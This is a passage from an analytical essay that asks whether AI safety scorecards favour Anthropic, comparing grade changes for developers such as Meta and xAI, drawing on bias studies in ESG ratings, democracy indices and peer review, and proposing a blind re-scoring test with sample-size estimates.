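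Some of that increase came from Meta's communication with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI advised Meta to answer its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Meta's grade for Information Sharing rose from D- to D+, and its grade for Governance & Accountability rose from D to D+. Based on the letter grades, these two improvements added about 0.15 to Meta's overall score, compared with 0.07 for its new framework. Simply answering the survey also earns credit, worth at most about 0.07 if reviewers weigh indicators equally.

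But Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a jury's $375 million verdict against the company over children's safety. So the panel was not simply rewarding Meta for cooperating.

Meta's rise counts against the claim that the raters keep outsiders at the bottom no matter how those companies behave. It fits fairly well with the milder complaint that outsiders rise by publishing what the raters want to read and answering their questions.

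### xAI's fall

xAI came fourth in Winter 2025 with 1.17 and seventh in Summer 2026 with 0.65. It had answered FLI's survey for the earlier edition but not for the later one. The timing suggests unequal evidence: reviewers knew less about xAI, so they gave it lower grades. Most of the drop was also in Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, the two domains where a missing survey should hurt most. If xAI had kept its earlier grades in both, it would have scored about 0.98 and come fifth.

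The other companies in the lower half make this explanation look much weaker.

| Developer | Answered in Winter 2025 | Answered in Summer 2026 | Change in overall score | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes | +0.22 | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | −0.11 | D+ to D- | D+ to D |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | −0.24 | D to F | C- to D |
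| xAI | Yes | No | −0.52 | D to F | C to D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | −0.55 | D to F | C- to D- |

DeepSeek answered neither survey and lost slightly more than xAI. Z.ai answered both and went from a D to an F for governance, just as xAI did. The three Chinese developers lost 0.30 on average. If their average loss reflects how much harsher the grading became for weak companies, only about 0.2 of xAI's drop was due to the missing survey, a change in its conduct or something else specific to xAI. This estimate is very rough because it relies on only three companies.

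A real decline in xAI's safety work could account for some of the fall in its score. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and described "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. They also cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of children. But xAI already had an F for Current Harms, so these reports couldn't lower that grade.

One detail about xAI, a company distant from the safety community, does favor the critics. In August 2025, xAI replaced its draft safety framework with a finished version. FLI listed this as progress, but xAI's grade for Safety Frameworks stayed at D+. The grade then fell to a D in Summer 2026, although the framework had not changed. However, rounding could be hiding a small gain followed by a small loss, and OpenAI, which also kept its old framework, could have lost a little without dropping to a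 lower letter grade.

A harsher panel, a missing survey and worse conduct would all have lowered xAI's score, and the published grades can't separate them.

Whatever happened at xAI, the harsher grading is a problem for FLI, which says its standards are absolute. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all went from some kind of D to an F for Risk Assessment within seven months. Their testing may have become worse, or reviewers may have stopped giving companies the benefit of the doubt when there was nothing to grade. FLI could find out by mixing a few Winter 2025 grading sheets in with the new ones for reviewers to grade again. Until it does, a change of 0.2 or 0.3 in a weak company's score could reflect a change in the panel's grading as easily as a change in the company's conduct.

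## How favoritism has been tested in other ratings, and a test for AI scorecards

Researchers studying ratings in finance, politics and science have also had to separate favoritism from real differences in quality, and some had far better data than AI scorecards provide. Their most useful studies compare scores for the same company, country or piece of work when only the rater's connection to it differs.

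### Shared owners and paying clients

Tallinn has put money into both Anthropic and the nonprofits that grade it. ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, offer a close parallel in finance. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) studied the ESG rater KLD. KLD belongs to a listed company, so its large shareholders are on record, and some of them also owned large stakes in firms that KLD rated. KLD gave these "sister firms" higher ratings than other firms, especially when the shared owner held a large stake in KLD.

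ESG raters that shared no owner with the sister firms did not score them higher, as they should have if the firms were better run. Sister firms with high initial ratings also tended to perform worse on ESG matters later, so KLD is unlikely to have spotted strengths that other raters missed.

Tang and colleagues also found modest evidence that shared owners helped firms learn how KLD rates them. Something similar may have happened when SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The researchers studied one rater in the early years of the market, and they don't claim to have proved which explanation is right.

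Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings*, studied ties that changed suddenly. In 2019 the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater, so companies already paying them for credit ratings became indirect clients of an ESG rater without doing anything themselves. Those companies' ESG ratings then rose by about 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The study covered more than 25,000 ratings and used three other ESG raters for comparison.

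This design rules out bias from raters who already liked a company before the purchase, because that bias would have raised the earlier ratings too. One remaining innocent explanation is that Moody's and S&P shared useful private information about their clients. That should have made the ratings more accurate, but they became worse at predicting later ESG news.

The nine overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a bias of the same relative size would be about 0.15 points, or a little over a third of Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. This isn't a forecast, because a nonprofit funded by donations has different incentives from a firm with paying clients. But it suggests that a realistic bias could be too small to notice in a table and still affect how two companies with close scores compare.

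A sudden change in ties would allow a similar test of the AI scorecards. For example, if Tallinn announced that he had sold all his Anthropic shares, researchers could check whether Anthropic's scores from the raters he supports then fell relative to its scores from other raters.

### Allies and compatriots

Freedom House, an American organization, rates how free each country is, and critics have long accused it of favoring friends of the United States. The political scientist Nils Steiner compared its ratings with several other democracy indices and checked whether a country's ties to the United States explained the differences. He found strong and consistent evidence of bias in the ratings from before 1988. The evidence for later years was weaker and less consistent, and most of those comparisons stop at 2000.

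Steiner considers it implausible that the pattern arose because Freedom House is more accurate than the other indices and the United States gets along better with real democracies. The pattern appeared when he compared Freedom House with several indices and used several measures of friendship. He also notes that all these indices share roughly the same idea of democracy, so his method can't reveal a Western slant common to all of them. A comparison of FLI with SaferAI has the same weakness, because both are mainly worried about catastrophic risk.

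In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, Bush and Platas (2024) looked at the individual experts behind such ratings by asking Ugandan and foreign specialists to rate Uganda with Freedom House's questions. The Ugandans rated their country about 11 points higher on a 100-point scale. On average, the foreigners put Uganda on the border between "not free" and "partly free", while the Ugandans put it well within "partly free".

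Bush and Platas suggest three reasons for such gaps, and these nearly match the three kinds of skew in AI scorecards. Locals may know different facts (unequal evidence), have a different idea of democracy (skewed criteria), or go easier on their own country (favoritism in grading). The researchers found some support for all three. The Ugandans followed more Ugandan news sources, for instance, but accounting for this did not remove the gap.

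To see whether the two groups had different standards, the researchers also asked them to rate imaginary situations. In one, a man plans to vote against the government in a regular election after a party has campaigned openly in the media. The foreigners gave this an average of 3.3 out of 4 for freedom, and the Ugandans gave it 2.5. Since the Ugandans were stricter about the imaginary country, general leniency doesn't explain why they rated Uganda higher than the foreigners did. AI scorecard graders could take the same kind of test by grading the policies of invented developers such as Alder and Birch.

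Bush and Platas then studied V-Dem, a research institute that collects ratings from thousands of experts on nearly every country. Experts gave their own countries about 7 points more out of 100 than foreign experts gave the countries they rated. The difference vanished when the researchers compared only experts rating the same country. They think particular countries and regions drove the original gap. Another possible reason is that V-Dem relies most on local experts in Europe, where many countries are very democratic. Similarly, we can learn little from the high scores that people close to Anthropic give it until we know how other people score it.

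V-Dem's more detailed questions gave a different result. Again comparing experts on the same country, locals were more positive on 43 of 71 indicators, more negative on 14 and no different on 14. Pure favoritism should push nearly all the ratings upward, so the mixed results suggest that the experts also differed in their knowledge of the facts and in their standards. If FLI published its reviewers' grades, researchers could check whether reviewers close to Anthropic gave it higher grades in all six domains or only in some.

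### Hiding names from reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences have tested favoritism more directly, by hiding authors' names from reviewers. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups and showed the authors' names to only one group. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

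Reviewers who saw names rated papers from well-known places more favorably than blind reviewers' opinions of those papers would predict. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a positive review, a top company's name would raise the chance to about 41%.

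The comparison depends on how well the blind reviewers' scores capture a paper's quality, but two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* shows that the statistical test in this study can find bias that isn't there when relevant variables are correlated. For example, if papers from top companies are better but the blind scores miss part of the difference, the missing part would look like an effect of the company's name.

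Anthropic may well write better safety policies than its rivals, so a test of AI scorecards that relied on a rough measure of quality would run into the same problem. A safer test would have two groups of people grade the same text, with only one group seeing the developer's name.

Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an orthopedics journal sent reviewers an invented paper that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors. Of the 119 reviewers who finished, those who could see the names were significantly more favorable than those who couldn't. Everyone read the same paper, so its quality couldn't explain the difference.

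Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the same journals under invented author names from unknown institutions. Editors or reviewers recognized three of the papers, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, so the rejections don't prove prestige bias. Reviewing is so erratic that many papers in such a group might have been rejected too. When a machine learning conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that a second round would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted in the first.

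Names don't always have a large effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 899 American public health professors each rated four research abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a poor country to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. A test of AI scorecards therefore needs many passages from each policy, because the result from any single passage could be misleading.

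These experiments are about fame or status, which is different from closeness. A reviewer can admire a famous laboratory without knowing anyone there. In Sweden, applicants for medical grants succeeded about 15% more often when personally affiliated with a committee member, according to *The cases for and against double-blind reviews*. That could be favoritism, or it could mean that committee members tend to work with strong researchers.

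### A model for AI scorecards

We can write the question about AI scorecards as a simple statistical model:

score(r,c) = rater average + company effect + g × closeness(r,c) + error

Here r is a rater and c is a company. The rater average accounts for some raters being harsher than others. The company effect is whatever raises or lowers a company's score with every rater, including its real safety practices. Closeness is 1 if the rater has a tie to the company and 0 if not. We want to estimate g, the number of points a tie adds. The error term covers everything else, such as a rater having a bad day.

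We can estimate g only if some raters are close to a company and others are not. Suppose every rater were close to Anthropic and gave it a bonus of 0.3. Anthropic would score 0.3 higher from every rater, as it would if it had better policies, and we could not distinguish the two explanations statistically. Adding raters would help only if some of them had no tie to Anthropic.

That is nearly the case here, because all three scorecards have some link to Anthropic through Tallinn and differ mainly in how strong it is. The model could treat closeness as a matter of degree, with 1 for a direct tie and perhaps 0.5 for an indirect one, but then the estimate of g would depend on arbitrary numbers.

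With one close rater and one outside rater, the calculation takes two subtractions. FLI, whose board includes an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, a gap of 0.38. Imagine an outside rater with no tie to either company that graded the same evidence on the same scale and gave Anthropic 2.10 and OpenAI 1.95, a gap of 0.15. Then

g = 0.38 − 0.15 = 0.23

The outside rater's harshness cancels out, and so does Anthropic's real advantage over OpenAI, because that advantage appears in both gaps. With these invented numbers, closeness would account for 0.23 of Anthropic's lead, leaving 0.15.

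The calculation works only if the two raters measure the same thing. Stanford's researchers have fewer ties to the safety community than FLI, but their index measures openness. Subtracting their gap from FLI's would therefore combine the effect of closeness with the effect of different criteria.

The fairest real comparison is between FLI's Winter 2025 Safety Frameworks grades and SaferAI's scores, because both raters applied SaferAI's indicators to essentially the same two policies. FLI gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each, and SaferAI's scores, from Stelling and colleagues, were 34% and 33%. These results show no sign that FLI's closer tie to Anthropic helped the company. But two companies with a C+ can be up to 0.4 points apart before rounding. SaferAI also isn't outside the safety community, so the comparison would not reveal a bonus that both raters gave.

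### What first place can and can't prove

If FLI ranked its nine companies at random, Anthropic would come first 11% of the time. That figure applies only if someone named Anthropic as the company likely to be favored before seeing the results. Otherwise, critics could have looked for ties between the safety community and whichever company came first.

Anthropic also came first of twelve at SaferAI and first of seven at AI Lab Watch. It would top all three rankings about once in 756 attempts (9 × 12 × 7) if they were random and independent, but the three raters are not independent. FLI's four editions aren't independent of each other either, because most of the companies, indicators and reviewers carry over from one edition to the next.

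Even a correct probability would only rule out random ranking. To choose between merit and favoritism, we need a result that is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose Anthropic would come first 90% of the time if it had the best practices and raters were fair, and 95% of the time if raters favored it. Its first place would then raise the odds of favoritism by a factor of only 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90), moving someone who started at 50% to about 51%.

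### A blind re-scoring

A blind re-scoring could show whether a company's name affects its score, which the rankings can't. Researchers would take passages from several companies' safety frameworks, pair each with one criterion, and prepare three versions: one with the company's real name, one with only "Company K", and one with another company's name. They would assign the versions to graders at random. For example, OpenAI's rules on who can stop a release would be labeled as OpenAI's for some graders, as Company K's for others, and as Anthropic's for the rest.

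Swapping the labels separates the effect of a company's name from the effect of its writing. If OpenAI's rules get a better grade when they're labeled as Anthropic's, the quality of Anthropic's policy can't be the reason.

But swapping labels means deceiving the graders, and Tomkins and colleagues made it a rule not to lie to anyone in their experiment. Researchers could warn graders that some labels will be false, but the graders might then ignore the labels, which would make any bias look smaller than it is. Researchers could also invent a company and vary one sentence about its background, so that half the graders read that former AI safety researchers founded it and half read that former advertising executives did.

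Each grader should see only named passages or only unnamed ones. Tomkins and colleagues decided against giving each reviewer both kinds of paper, partly because it would encourage reviewers to compare how they treated the two groups.

Half the graders should come from the safety community and half from outside it. Outsiders could include people who audit banks, inspect aircraft or test consumer products, as long as they have no ties to an AI developer. If only outsiders took part, the test could not show whether the people who actually grade AI companies are fair.

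Having both groups also lets us separate the effect of closeness from that of fame. Suppose Anthropic's name adds 0.4 points when people from the safety community grade its policy and 0.1 when outsiders do. The 0.1 is probably due to general reputation, and we would attribute the remaining 0.3 to closeness, or g in the model. If the name added 0.4 in both groups, Anthropic would still have an unfair advantage, but its ties to the safety community would not explain it.

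The organizers must settle the criteria before anyone sees a grade. They could use SaferAI's checklists or the simpler set in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which has seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. Neither is neutral, because SaferAI and GovAI, where the rubric's three writers worked, both have ties to the safety community. Those ties matter less here because the test compares grades for the same text under the same criteria.

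One of the seven criteria, however, is how likely a company is to keep its promises, and nobody can judge that fairly without knowing which company it is. A grader who knows that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge has good reason to doubt its new promises, so hiding the company's name can remove relevant facts as well as prejudice. The organizers could leave this criterion out or give every grader the same short account of the company's record.

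Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric: surveys, audits and Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade a policy, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. A survey is best for a blind test, because in a workshop one participant who recognized the policy could tell everyone else.

The organizers should also publish their analysis plan in advance. Bush and Platas did this for their Ugandan survey, but later decided to exclude anyone who couldn't name the speaker of Uganda's parliament, which removed 31 people. They disclosed the change, and it may well have improved the study. But in a dispute this heated, either side would distrust a rule that someone added after seeing the answers.

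### How many grades the test needs

A small test could easily miss a real bias. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of grades in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the grades, and δ is the smallest difference we want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size δ.

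Suppose we want to detect a bias of 0.3 grade points, about a third of a letter, and assume that grades for the same passage have a standard deviation of 0.7. Then n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.09, or about 86 grades with Anthropic's name and 86 without it. Organizers would need a small trial to find the actual standard deviation, because FLI doesn't publish individual grades and SaferAI's researchers revised their scores together until they mostly agreed.

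| What the test should detect | Standard deviation | Grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| A name effect of 0.3 | 0.7 | 86 in each of two groups |
| A name effect of 0.3, with less agreement among graders | 0.9 | 142 in each of two groups |
| A name effect of 0.15 | 0.7 | 342 in each of two groups |
| A name effect 0.3 larger in the safety community than among outsiders | 0.7 | 171 in each of four groups |

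The second row describes a real possibility. Information Matters' *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see authors' names. Only the last row measures closeness, and it requires 684 grades for Anthropic alone.

These figures assume that every grade comes from a different person. If each person grades four Anthropic passages, a lenient grader will tend to be lenient on all four, so those grades provide less information than grades from four different people. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's grades, the first row would need about 138 grades per group instead of 86, but only 35 people per group to give them.

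FLI's panel is far too small for this test. Seven reviewers grading all six domains would produce at most 42 grades for Anthropic. If half of those were blind, the test could reliably detect only a bias of at least about 0.6 points, which is much larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A blind round at FLI would still be a sensible precaution, but a finding of "no significant bias" would be only weak evidence that the grades were unbiased.

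### Disguising a famous policy

Removing a company's name may not be enough to hide its identity from graders. Stelling and colleagues found only twelve companies with published frameworks, and anyone who works on AI safety has probably read several of them. Such a grader would recognize Anthropic from the title "Responsible Scaling Policy" and OpenAI from "Preparedness Framework". Other features are harder to remove. A grader can't properly assess Anthropic's governance without knowing about its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but many experts would recognize the company from even a vague description of a special trust that reviews certain decisions.

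Removing names from research papers also doesn't always hide who wrote them. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. They also cite research in which human reviewers often guessed wrong. Guessing who wrote an AI policy would be much easier, because graders would be choosing among twelve companies instead of thousands of researchers.

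An editor could rewrite all the passages in the same plain style and replace each company's special terms with ordinary words. But this might remove differences that matter, such as "we will pause" versus "we may pause", so a second person should compare every rewritten promise with the original. Short passages also help, since one paragraph on bug bounties reveals less about which company wrote it than a whole policy does.

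The organizers should then ask every grader to guess the company and say how confident they are. They should keep the graders who guess correctly, because those graders probably know the subject best, even though recognition makes the bias look smaller. If half of the blind graders recognize Anthropic's policy and grade it as they would with the name attached, a true effect of 0.3 will show up as 0.15, which takes four times as many grades to detect.

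Outsiders are less likely to recognize the policies, so hiding the name would work better on them than on the safety community. The test would therefore tend to underestimate the community's favoritism relative to the outsiders'. Swapping the labels would partly correct for this, because a grader who reads an unfamiliar company's paragraph under Anthropic's name has less reason to suspect that the label is wrong.

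### The data that exist

SaferAI has published 65 scores for each of 12 companies, with quotations and reasons. This is much of the material needed for a blind re-scoring. Anyone could take the 130 entries for Anthropic and OpenAI, remove the company names and scores, and ask new graders to score the quotations.

This test has a weakness, because SaferAI's researchers knew whose policy they were reading when they picked the quotations. If they searched Anthropic's policy more thoroughly than OpenAI's, the new graders' scores would be biased too. Someone else should therefore search the full documents again for a sample of criteria. The same method would help check G42's score. If outsiders scored G42's framework clearly lower than SaferAI did but agreed with SaferAI about other companies, we would have reason to think that SaferAI graded its own advice too generously.

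SaferAI's scores also allow a test for skewed criteria without new grading. Anthropic owes its one-point lead over OpenAI to governance, one of four groups of criteria that each count for 25%. If governance counted for less than about 19% and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. So Anthropic's first place at SaferAI, unlike its first place at FLI, depends on a fairly small difference in weights. But equal weights are the obvious default, and nothing suggests that SaferAI chose them to help Anthropic.

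The most valuable missing data are the grades each FLI reviewer gave. The reviewers all read the same evidence, so comparing their grades would avoid most of the problems with comparing different scorecards. Instead of publishing the grades, FLI could give them to an independent statistician, with reviewers' names replaced by numbers and each reviewer's ties listed. The statistician could check whether reviewers whose groups received Tallinn's money put Anthropic further ahead of OpenAI than the other reviewers did. With seven reviewers, only a large difference would be detectable, but FLI could repeat the analysis with every edition.

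Researchers would also need the missing facts about ties, such as Tallinn's current stake in Anthropic. Otherwise, they could easily record a closeness of 0 for a rater with an undisclosed tie, which would usually lead them to underestimate g.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Each kind of skew would produce a different result, and the predictions are best written down before anyone collects the grades. The thresholds below are judgment calls, and critics and raters could agree on others beforehand.

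| Kind of skew | Test | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoritism in grading | Grade the same passages with and without names, in the safety community and outside it | Anthropic's name adds clearly more in the safety community than among outsiders | The difference is near zero, and the margin of error rules out 0.3 points |
| Skewed criteria | Ask outsiders to choose criteria and weights before they see any scores, then grade all companies again | Anthropic loses at least half of its lead over OpenAI | Its lead stays about the same |
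| Unequal evidence | Grade every company twice, once with everything known and once with only the kinds of evidence available for all | Companies that skipped FLI's survey move much closer to those that answered | The gaps barely change |

The safety community's graders could also be harsher when they see Anthropic's name. That wouldn't be very surprising, since many of them signed or supported *The MisAnthropic Statement*. If they are harsher, Anthropic leads despite their bias against it, and its published scores may be slightly too low.

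A result that isn't statistically significant should not count as proof of fairness. With 86 grades per group, the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.21 points. If Anthropic's name appeared to add 0.05 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.26, which rules out a bias of 0.3. If it appeared to add 0.15, the range would be −0.06 to 0.36. That range includes both zero and 0.3, so the organizers would have to collect more grades.

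The test of evidence needs particular care because leaving out the survey also hides real differences between companies. If Meta's score fell without its answers about whistleblowing, that would show that the survey helped Meta, but not that Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, has an equally good undisclosed policy.
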